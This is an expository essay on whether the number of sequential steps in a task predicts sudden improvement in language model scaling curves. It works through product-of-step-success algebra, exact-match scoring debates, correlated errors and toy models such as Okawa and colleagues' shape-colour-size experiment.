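# Does Compositional Depth Predict Abrupt Improvement on Multi-Step Language Model Tasks?

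## Multi-step tasks, scaling curves and what counts as abrupt

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next words of a text from the words before them. After a developer trains it on a large body of text, people can give it other tasks by typing a sum or a question and taking the words it adds as the answer. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could multiply two-digit numbers this way although nobody had trained it to. Some tasks chain several steps, so that an early mistake spoils everything after it. A fairly common view is that, as models grow, they improve more suddenly at these chained tasks than at others. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "chained" and "suddenly" mean.

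### Scale, loss and the scaling curve

A model's scale covers three quantities: its number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), the amount of text it trains on, and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted results against compute and against parameters and got curves of similar shape, because developers had mostly raised the two together. But DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same compute to train, even though Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion.

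What scale buys most dependably is a lower loss. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one; formally, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and adds that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after this first stage of training. A loss scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls. In the simple version that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use for illustration, a model with N parameters has loss

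L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. With α = −0.1, every doubling of the model cuts the loss by about 7%, whether the doubling starts from a million parameters or from a hundred billion.

The law relates loss to scale, not to time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Abilities can therefore improve sharply from one year to the next without any bend in their scaling curves.

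A scaling curve plots performance on a task, rather than loss, against scale, usually on a logarithmic axis where each equal step multiplies scale by the same factor. Many curves climb steadily, but others stay flat over a wide range of scales and then rise. Wei and colleagues proposed the term "emergent ability" for the second kind, meaning an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats the best-known accuracy figures, which are 1% for a model of about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

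Those percentages come from exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Partial credit rewards each correct part. If the answer is 3000 and the model writes 3900, exact match gives it zero, while scoring by digit gives it 75%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates much of the apparent suddenness. Berti and colleagues reply that partial credit has its own problems in arithmetic, because a model that writes 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7000.

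### Compositional depth

Compositional depth is the number of steps a solver must take in sequence because each uses the result of the one before. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by representing a procedure as a graph, with a node for each value computed and arrows to it from the values it depends on. It defines reasoning depth as the length of the longest path from an input. A separate measure, the number of nodes divided by the depth, shows how much of the work can be done in parallel. Since the graph represents a procedure, a task's depth depends on the procedure used to solve it.

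Adding 1445 and 1555 by the method taught in school takes four steps in a fixed order, so the depth is four. The units add up to 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The tens add up to only 9, but the carry makes them 10, and the same happens in the hundreds. The last carry then raises the thousands from 2 to 3. In 1445 + 1232, every column adds up to less than 9, so there are no carries. Four people could each add one column and combine their digits, so the depth is one, although both sums have four-digit inputs and four-digit answers.

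Long chains of this sort are rare. A column that sums to ten or more always produces a carry, and one that sums to eight or less never does. The incoming carry matters only when a column's two digits sum to exactly nine, as 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs do. With random digits, the chance that two given neighbouring columns both depend on an incoming carry is therefore 1 in 100. Adding digits to a random addition problem lengthens the answer much faster than it lengthens the chain.

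Small networks trained on addition seem to divide the work along the same lines. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. He found that the first layer, or processing stage, mostly adds the digits in each position, and the second works out where a carry is due and applies it. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit sums and found that it learned each digit of the answer almost separately. It handled cases like 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column whose digits sum to nine, but failed on cases like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two.

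Factual questions can also require a chain of steps. "In what year was the director of this film born?" takes two hops, or fact retrievals. The first finds the director and the second finds the director's birth year. The second hop cannot start until the first has produced a name, so the depth is two, and the answer is a single number. Copying out a twenty-digit number has a depth of one despite its long answer, because no digit depends on any other. Answer length still affects scoring, because a long answer is harder to match exactly whether or not its parts form a chain.

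The number of facts a question needs is no better a guide. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", a sample question from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), also takes two retrievals, but they can happen in either order or at once, with a comparison at the end. The same question about ten people would need ten facts, but still no retrieval would depend on another. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment that divided the source texts among separate windows, so that the model read each text without seeing the others. For two models, of 7.5 and 17 billion parameters, this improved answers to comparison questions and worsened answers to "bridge" questions, in which one lookup depends on another. In a question about Radiohead, for example, a sentence about Thom Yorke's birthplace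 is of little use to a reader who doesn't yet know that Yorke is the band's singer.

The wording of a question does not settle its depth either. For *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), researchers examined by hand 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies paragraphs along with each question, and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. One question asked what government position was held by an actress in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A reader could answer it without considering the film, because looking for an actress who held a government position was enough to find the right paragraph. A task with many such shortcuts around the intended steps has less depth than it appears to have.

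Depth also differs from difficulty in general, since a task can evidently be hard, and show improvement only at large scale, for reasons unrelated to depth. In the Word in Context test, a model must determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The task has no obvious chain of steps and a one-word answer, yet Wei and colleagues report that, given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Only Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, rose above chance.

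A model may answer a multi-step question immediately, with any intermediate steps taking place inside the network. This is called latent reasoning. It may instead write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought. On the film question, a chain-of-thought would state the director's name first, and the model could then use that name as part of its input when predicting the year. The task still has a depth of two, but the network no longer has to complete both hops in one go.

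### Four meanings of "abrupt"

People sometimes call a scaling curve abrupt when it merely rises late. Shifting a curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape delays the improvement but doesn't make it steeper. The model might need a hundred times more scale to reach each level of accuracy.

A steep curve is another thing. Its steepness shows in the transition width, the factor by which scale must grow for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. A width of 100 is a gentle climb across two powers of ten, and a width of 2 means that one doubling does nearly all the work. A delay leaves the width alone. (On an ordinary axis a delayed curve would actually look gentler. A task with a width of 100 that starts its climb at 0.1 billion parameters needs 9.9 billion more to finish it; one that starts at 10 billion needs 990 billion more.)

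Late improvement is easy to mistake for abrupt improvement because developers train few large models. Suppose six models have 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 300 billion parameters, and accuracy on an easy task follows a smooth S-shaped curve of width 100. The models score 10%, 24%, 50%, 74%, 90% and nearly 100%, which looks like steady progress. On a second task, the curve has the same shape, but reaching any given accuracy takes a model 100 times larger. The scores are now 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 74%. On a test of fifty questions, the two smallest models would most likely get nothing right, and the chart would show a flat line and then a sudden jump. The line looks flat because the small models are on the low tail of the curve, and the jump looks sudden because most of the climb falls between 10 and 300 billion parameters, where there are no models to show it.

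The addition figures have this problem. The GPT-3 family has eight sizes, but none between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from 8% to 80%. If accuracy only rises with scale, those two points are equally compatible with a width barely above 1 and a width well over 13. They show that accuracy rose late, but not how steeply.

Improvement can also be called abrupt when results from small models don't show that it is coming. Whether they do depends on what is measured in the small models as well as on the curve. Wei and colleagues looked at six emergent tasks and found that small models' loss was already improving while their scores were still near zero or near chance, but the researchers could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a harder case.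 On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, performance improved only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. The score of a small model that has not reached such a threshold is little help in predicting where the threshold lies.

Finally, accuracy might really jump from one value to another at some exact scale. No finite set of models could prove this, because accuracy might always have risen steeply but continuously between two neighbouring sizes. The most direct evidence comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each scale on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting point. According to Berti and colleagues, runs near the critical scale fell into two clusters, one that failed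 and one that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with scale. With only one run per size, a run could fail at one size and the next size's run could succeed, so the chart would show a jump even though the probability of success rose smoothly.

A curve can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, since it can rise late but gradually, or steeply but predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence as improvement that is both sharp and unpredictable. The definition from Wei and colleagues doesn't limit the range of scales over which performance improves, so a slow climb qualifies if it starts late enough and small models showed no sign of it.

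### The hypothesis

The idea that depth is linked to abrupt improvement dates from 2022, when the paper introducing BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, reported that tasks with sudden breakthroughs often involve several steps or components, or brittle scoring. Wei and colleagues suggested two possible reasons that year. A task that needs l steps of sequential computation might need a network whose number of layers grows at least in proportion to l. And if only the final answer earns credit, steady gains on the separate steps could look like a sudden improvement. They did not think scoring could be the whole explanation, and they found no clear trend when they sorted BIG-Bench tasks by keyword. For future work, they suggested building a synthetic task from several sub-tasks to measure how performance on the whole task changes as each sub-task improves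 with scale.

The argument about layers concerns when a model can succeed at all. It gives a reason to expect a delay, perhaps ending at a sharp threshold, but no particular reason to expect improvement over a narrower range of scales once the network is deep enough. Toy models have the same ambiguity between delayed and abrupt improvement. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a model can perform a combined task only once it has learned all n of the separate abilities, which readers often take to imply a sudden rise. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), combining more skills delays competence to a larger scale. Both papers count the abilities or skills being combined, which need not form a chain.

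A testable version of the hypothesis compares tasks that differ only in compositional depth, with answer length, number of facts needed, difficulty of single steps and scoring method held fixed. It predicts that deeper tasks have scaling curves with smaller transition widths. A separate, weaker claim is that deeper tasks improve at larger scales but have curves of the same width. The two claims cannot be distinguished using plots with only one or two large models. Some of the difference between the curves of deeper and shallower tasks follows from algebra. A model's step success rate is the probability that it gets a step right, given correct inputs to that step. If the model must get every step right, its accuracy on the chain is the product of those rates, and the effect of this multiplication on the curve can be calculated.

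## How multiplying step success rates shapes a scaling curve

Suppose a task has n steps and a model earns credit only by completing all of them. If its success rate is q at every step and errors at different steps are independent, its accuracy on the task is qⁿ. On a ten-step task, accuracy is about 0.1% when q is 50% and 35% when q is 90%. A steady improvement in q therefore seems to produce a sudden improvement in qⁿ, which is probably the most common reason for expecting deep tasks to improve abruptly. The shape of a scaling curve also depends on how q grows with model size, because the curve plots accuracy against size.

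### A delay with no change of shape

Schaeffer and colleagues derived q from the loss scaling law. Since loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is the exponential of minus the loss. Writing a for their −α, to make the exponent positive, gives

q(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

where N is the number of parameters. The constant c is the size at which q reaches 37%, and a larger a means that failures shrink faster as models grow. Their steps are tokens, such as the digits of a sum, but the algebra works for any kind of step. If n independent steps must all succeed, accuracy is

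A(N) = exp(−n(c/N)^a)

Moving n inside the bracket turns n(c/N)^a into (n^(1/a)·c/N)^a. The chain therefore has the curve of a single step, with n^(1/a)·c in place of c, and a model needs n^(1/a) times as many parameters to reach any given accuracy. Taking logarithms twice gives the same result in the form of a double-log plot:

ln(−ln A) = ln n + a·ln c − a·ln N

This is a straight line in ln N with slope −a, and it falls as accuracy rises. Depth appears only in the ln n term, so greater depth raises the line without changing its slope.

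The transition width follows directly. Accuracy is 10% when n(c/N)^a equals 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) and 90% when it equals 0.105. The ratio of these numbers is 21.9, and n cancels out of it, so the width is 21.9^(1/a), or e^(3.08/a), for a chain of any length. With a = 1 and c = 1 billion parameters, the sizes are:

| Steps (n) | Parameters for 10% accuracy | For 50% | For 90% | Transition width |
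|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 billion | 1.4 billion | 9.5 billion | 22 |
| 2 | 0.87 billion | 2.9 billion | 19 billion | 22 |
| 5 | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 47 billion | 22 |
| 10 | 4.3 billion | 14 billion | 95 billion | 22 |

Changing a has a much larger effect. At a = 2, the width is 4.7 and ten steps delay the curve by a factor of 3.2. At a = 0.5, the width is 478 and the delay is a factor of 100. Depth therefore causes the longest delays on tasks with the most gradual curves.

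The exponent has to describe the steps of the task, not text in general. With a = 0.1, the value from the earlier loss-law example, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would take a 25-trillion-fold increase in model size. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger exponents from fitting formulas of this kind to twelve benchmarks. When training data is plentiful, the exponent for model size is 0.82 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.44 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With those exponents, the same rise in accuracy would take size increases of about 43-fold and 1,070-fold, respectively.

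In the product model, depth can't explain this difference, even though the mathematics problems take more steps, because a chain has the same exponent as its steps. The results on HellaSwag and HumanEval also count against depth as the explanation. The exponent is 0.71 on HellaSwag, where the model only picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and 0.37 on HumanEval, where it writes short programs.

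How well the straight line describes real models is less settled. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a version with training compute in place of model size, and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K. However, the fits left out models scoring less than 5 points above chance, so they provide little evidence about the low end of the curve, where people look for emergence. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance depends on pretraining loss, and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.

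### Why longer chains look sharper

Multiplying step success rates produces a sharp rise in task success when the horizontal axis is the step success rate. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates this with coins. As the chance of heads on a single coin rises, the chance that all k coins land heads rises much more sharply. For ten coins, raising each coin's chance of heads from 79% to 99% raises the chance of all heads from 10% to 90%.

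But a model's step success rate, q, rises slowly over that last stretch. With a = 1, going from 79% to 99% takes a 22-fold increase in model size, the same as going from 10% to 90%. The slow final gains in q therefore cancel out the steepness that multiplication adds.

A lack of small models can hide the start of an early curve, just as gaps between large models can hide the rise of a late one. With a = 1 and c = 1 billion again, models of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters score 37%, 72%, 90%, 97% and 99% on one step, which looks like a curve levelling off. On ten steps they score 0.005%, 4%, 37%, 72% and 90%, which looks like a sudden takeoff. The single-step curve would show the same takeoff if the chart included models of 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, which would score 0.005% and 4%.

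*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for a different measure of success, in which a model must rank the right token among its top few candidates many times in a row. The paper attributes emergence to the resulting S-shaped curves, but the curve for a single token has the same shape, shifted to the left.

### When depth does sharpen the curve

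The exact cancellation depends on the formula for q. A common alternative is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S. With x = ln N,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x₀ is the point at which q reaches 50% and k sets the slope. Differentiating qⁿ gives a slope of nk·qⁿ(1 − q). This is greatest when q = n/(n+1), so the steepest slope of the chain's curve is k(n/(n+1))^(n+1).

| Steps (n) | Steepest slope | Transition width at k = 1 |
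|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25k | 81 |
| 2 | 0.30k | 40 |
| 5 | 0.33k | 27 |
| 10 | 0.35k | 24 |
| Very large | 0.37k | 22 |

Here depth does sharpen the curve, mostly over the first few steps. But even an infinitely long chain narrows it no more than a 42% increase in k would, while doubling k cuts the single-step width from 81 to 9. The limit of 22 matches the earlier formula with a = k because a long chain can succeed only when its steps are near the top of the logistic curve, where the failure rate shrinks as a power of N.

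On a double-log plot, accuracies from 10% to 90% occupy a vertical band 3.08 units high. Going from one step to n steps raises the curve by ln n, which is equivalent to moving the band down the single-step curve by ln n. If that curve is straight, the band covers the same range of model sizes wherever it sits. If the curve gets steeper as models grow, longer chains rise from 10% to 90% accuracy over a narrower range of sizes, and if it flattens, they do so over a wider one.

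The effect can be large. If the single-step failure rate fell exponentially with model size, as e^(−N/c), the width would be 22 for one step, 2.9 for ten and 1.8 for a hundred. If the single-step success rate q instead levelled off at 98%, a ten-step chain could never exceed 82%, so it would not complete the climb. Loss scaling laws are power laws, so they give no reason to expect the exponential case. In these examples, whether depth changes the width depends on the shape of the single-step curve.

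### Steps that improve at different rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, defined three types of growth by the shape of the curve on the double-log plot. A straight line is "scaling law growth". A convex curve, whose downward slope becomes gentler as models grow, is "sub-scaling law growth". A concave curve, whose downward slope becomes steeper, is "super-scaling law growth" or "accelerated emergence". All three can look like a sudden rise on an ordinary plot of accuracy, but only accelerated emergence is faster than a straight-line forecast from small models.

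Telling them apart requires measuring very low success rates. The researchers therefore had each model answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers were right, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts, and divided the number of right answers by the number of attempts. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's success rate on HumanEval. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, also using the loss on the hardest ones, and predicted 5.99%, which matched the result to two decimal places. A single line fitted to the averages gave a prediction of 6.55%.

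Their Theorem 2 concerns a chain whose steps each follow scaling law growth, but with their own constants and exponents. Let wᵢ = (cᵢ/N)^(aᵢ) for step i. The chain's accuracy is the exponential of minus the sum of these terms, so on the double-log plot its height is

F = ln(Σwᵢ)

Since each wᵢ changes at the rate −aᵢwᵢ as x = ln N increases, the first and second derivatives are

F′ = −Σaᵢwᵢ / Σwᵢ

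F″ = Σaᵢ²wᵢ / Σwᵢ − (Σaᵢwᵢ / Σwᵢ)²

The first derivative is minus a weighted average of the exponents. The second derivative is their weighted variance, which cannot be negative and is zero only when all the exponents are equal. The curve is therefore convex unless every step improves at the same rate. Hu and colleagues reach this conclusion by an equivalent argument, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

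A chain of unequal steps improves more slowly than a scaling law would predict. Larger models rarely fail at the fast-improving steps, so further progress depends on the slow ones. For example, two steps with c = 1 billion and exponents of 1 and 0.5 have widths of 22 and 478 separately, and about 130 together. Extending the double-log line from the point where the chain reaches 10% would predict 90% after a 57-fold increase in size. It actually takes about a 130-fold increase, so the chain falls short of the forecast rather than improving abruptly.

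The theorem assumes that the single steps follow straight lines. If they accelerate, a chain can accelerate too, and a chain of identical steps has exactly the same bend as one step. The theorem rules out only multiplication as the source of the acceleration.

Averaging over unlike questions also widens a curve. With a = 1, a benchmark of half one-step and half ten-step questions has a width of 81, although each half has a width of 22. HumanEval problems also vary in difficulty. Between the 0.03- and 1.5-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, success on one easy problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while success on a hard one rose from zero to 0.8%. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports a compatible result from its own model, in which a broad spread of difficulty gives smooth curves and clusters of similar difficulty can give step-like ones. A benchmark of uniformly deep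 questions might therefore look more abrupt than a mixed one because of the similarity of its questions rather than their depth.

### Several routes to the same answer

Theorem 3 describes how accelerated emergence can occur while the parts still grow smoothly. Suppose a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out some procedure, and any one of them can produce the answer. Hu and colleagues describe the outcome as a majority vote, but their formula takes the success rate of the best circuit. On the double-log plot, each circuit is a straight line and higher accuracy is lower down. The model's curve follows whichever line is lowest, so any bend in it is downwards, towards faster growth.

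For example, one circuit might rely on memorised associations and succeed at the rate exp(−4/N^0.1), with N in billions of parameters, while another applies a general method and succeeds at the rate exp(−100/N). At 1, 10 and 30 billion parameters, the memorising circuit does better, with success rates of 1.8%, 4.2% and 5.8%. The general method overtakes it at about 36 billion, so a model with 100 billion parameters scores 37%, compared with the 8% predicted by extrapolating from the three smaller models.

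The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples keeps training and then suddenly does well on new ones. The researchers found that a two-circuit formula fitted some in-context learning tasks better than a straight line did, but they call their validation "superficial" and don't claim to have found the circuits.

Steps can also be alternatives, where only one needs to succeed. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a model has t attempts at a skill and needs only one to work, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − r)^t, where r is the success rate of one attempt. The paper reports that more attempts make accuracy rise more sharply with model size. If r is logistic in ln N, the curve is a mirror image of the chain's, so more attempts shift it left instead of right, and its steepest slope has the same ceiling of 0.37k. A study that counts "reasoning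 steps" without saying whether all of them or only one must succeed could therefore find that more steps make improvement come later or earlier.

Together, the two theorems fit poorly with the usual explanation of abrupt improvement. Relative to a scaling law, growth is slower when a task requires several unequal steps and faster when it offers several alternative routes. A shortcut around the chain of steps is one such route, so a task with a shortcut may have a more abrupt curve than the chain itself.

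### Does exact match create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues base their argument about all-or-nothing scoring on the product formula. If an answer has L tokens and each is correct with probability q, exact-match accuracy is about q^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − q), which is linear in q. The same outputs can therefore seem to improve suddenly when scored by exact match and gradually when scored by the number of wrong tokens.

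Their tests went beyond GPT-3's arithmetic. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified by hand on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the right option gets, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on purpose in image classifiers, which improved gradually on single images but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when credit required labelling every image in a set correctly.

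The images are relevant to depth because labelling one doesn't depend on labelling another. The n in the product formula counts the parts that must all be right, in whatever order a model does them. Copying a twenty-digit number has a depth of one but n = 20. Under exact match, the formula therefore makes the same predictions for a shallow task with a long answer as for a deep task. Multiple-choice grading can also produce a jump with only one choice to get right, so a jump doesn't require depth.

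The formula also does not fully support the claim that exact match creates the jump. The share of tokens that a model gets right is q, and with the power-law form of q, its curve is as wide as the curve of q^L on a logarithmic axis. Switching from exact match to partial credit therefore makes the improvement visible earlier but no more gradual on that axis. Much of the apparent jump must then come from what a test can detect. If q is 50% on a ten-part answer, partial credit gives 50%, but exact match gives about 0.1%, and a test of a hundred questions will usually record zero. Schaeffer and colleagues treat small test sets as a secondary cause, but when they generated more arithmetic questions, every model they tested scored above chance under exact match.

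The main reply is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. On Windows on Theory, Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require every part to succeed. Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain why exact match improves so suddenly. They kept exact match as the criterion and measured it more finely.

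This reply is consistent with the algebra. Someone who knows the parts of a task can measure q in small models, extrapolate it and raise it to the right power. The gain under exact match is then both useful and predictable. Barak's stronger point is that we often don't know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable parts before we can solve it. In those cases, we have no q to measure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise notes that predicting task performance remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics.

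*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step questions and fitted a linear regression to all but the top five. The regression predicted the top five models' accuracy at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated along the chain. That is possible, but accumulating errors should make the predictions worse step by step, and these failed only at the end.

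### Correlated errors and self-correction

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation. The approximation sometimes works well. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), accuracy fell roughly exponentially with task complexity. But this result describes how one model's accuracy falls as tasks get longer, and doesn't establish how accuracy on a task of fixed length rises with scale.

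Step success rates can be multiplied even when the steps aren't independent. The chance of getting every step right is the chance of getting the first right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, and so on. The product can be wrong if a researcher replaces these conditional rates with an average over all steps, including those that follow a mistake.

The difference can be large. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents (models that carry out programming work) on tasks where they must keep building on their own code. Across all models, steps succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps and solved 18.5% of the tasks. If steps were independent, a chain of ten at that step success rate would succeed only 0.35% of the time, and a chain of three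 would succeed about 18% of the time. Some of this clustering of successes and failures surely reflects differences in task difficulty or model strength, rather than one mistake causing the next.

When successes cluster in this way, a chain behaves as if it had fewer steps. In the extreme case, a model gets either every step right or every step wrong, and the chain is no harder than one step. If the effective number of steps is the same at every model size, clustering reduces the delay but doesn't change the width. If that number varies with model size, the width changes too, and it shrinks when larger models' successes cluster more.

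Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the models' past answers to control how many were wrong. Models did worse at turn 100 when more of those answers were wrong, and this was true of larger models too when they answered without written reasoning.

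This effect doesn't lower exact-match scores further, since the first mistake has already failed the task, but it does lower partial credit. They also found that even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though it improved with model size. This decline does affect the product. Later steps in such a chain are harder than earlier ones, so a longer chain has a greater delay than n^(1/a). But the decline isn't inevitable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the error rate on single moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Each agent received the strategy in its prompt, and the researchers measured errors on separate moves with correct inputs.

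*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error. If all 100 tokens of an answer have a 1% error rate, the whole answer is right 37% of the time. If only five have that error rate and the other 95 have a rate of 0.01%, it is right 94% of the time. In that case, the number of key tokens is a better value for n than the length of the answer.

Models may also notice an error and repair it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accordingly counts a failure only once the model can no longer recover the intended meaning, although earlier drift leaves less room for later mistakes. A simple extension of the product formula shows what repair does to the curve. If a model repairs a share s of its errors before they spoil later steps, then, when errors are rare, accuracy is roughly

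A(N) = exp(−n(1 − s)(c/N)^a)

If s is constant, repair moves the curve back to the left. At s = 90%, a ten-step chain has about the same curve as a single step without repair. If larger models also repair a larger share of their errors, the curve becomes steeper. If the unrepaired share shrinks in proportion to 1/N^b, the exponent becomes a + b. When a and b are both 1, the transition width falls from 22 to 4.7, whatever the number of steps.

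## Toy models in which composed abilities appear suddenly

In the power-law product formula, extra steps delay improvement. Other toy models of combined abilities seem to produce a sudden rise instead. Some of them follow a single model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes, and most combine abilities that don't depend on one another's results. Both differences affect what these toy models imply about depth.

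### Shapes, colours and sizes

The best-known experiment is reported in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues. It studied image models over training time, rather than language models over increasing scale. The models were diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Each model received a short code specifying whether to draw a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small.

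These attributes allow eight combinations, which the researchers arranged as the corners of a cube. In this "concept graph", edges join combinations that differ in one attribute, and the concept distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. The 5,000 training images showed only the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. Of the four combinations left out, three (such as the large blue triangle) are at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

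The researchers trained a simple classifier for each attribute and scored the drawings by multiplying the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the requested shape, colour and size. By the fourth epoch, or pass through the training images, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth epoch it drew mostly in red, the more common colour in the training set. It learned to use blue for combinations at distance 1 around epoch 20, and for the small blue triangle around epoch 40, when the score for that combination rose suddenly. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, accuracy again rose first for the combinations at the shortest distances. This order held only partly on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, where one new combination improved before the training combinations did.

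Okawa and colleagues also calculated an additive score, which gives separate credit for each attribute. For the small blue triangle, this score rose smoothly while the product rose suddenly. They consider the smooth curve deceptive, because a small red triangle does not match the code. They hypothesize that this kind of multiplication explains part of the emergence seen in large networks, but they warn against applying the results directly to them.

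The curves for the separate attributes suggest a more limited role for multiplication. Shape and size were already good by the time colour, the bottleneck, improved. If shape and size each score 95% while colour goes from 5% to 95%, the product rises from 4.5% to 86% and the average from 65% to 95%. Multiplication explains why the score stayed low until the model had learned colour, but the final rise is steep mostly because the model learned colour so quickly at the end, which multiplication doesn't explain.

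The attributes don't have to be determined in sequence either. A model can determine a triangle's colour without first determining its size, so the task has a compositional depth of one. Concept distance measures how far a request is from the training examples, not how many steps the request takes.

### Coin flips in parallel

To explain the sudden rise, Okawa and colleagues offer a simple formula. A task needs n abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning any ability that it still lacks. It learns each ability independently of the others and never forgets one. After t steps, the probability that it has all n is

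P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The researchers conclude that learning is much sharper for larger n. With p = 0.01, the formula gives these times:

| Abilities (n) | Steps to reach 10% | 50% | 90% | Length of the 10–90% interval | Ratio of its end to its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 | 22 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 | 1.8 |

On an ordinary time axis, the curve for a hundred abilities rises a little more gradually than the curve for one. It is sharper only on a logarithmic axis, where the width of the rise depends on the ratio of its end time to its start time. When n is large, P is close to exp(−n(1 − p)^t), and multiplying n by ten moves the whole curve about 229 steps to the right. This shift adds the same number of steps to both times, so the rise takes equally long but the ratio gets closer to one.

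The probability of still lacking an ability, (1 − p)^t, falls exponentially with time. These ratios therefore match the widths for a chain whose single-step failure rate falls exponentially with scale, and differ from the constant width of the power-law formula. The exponential form depends on p being the same for every ability. If one of ten abilities has p = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the 10–90% interval runs from about 247 to 2,301 steps, a ratio of 9.3 rather than 2.9.

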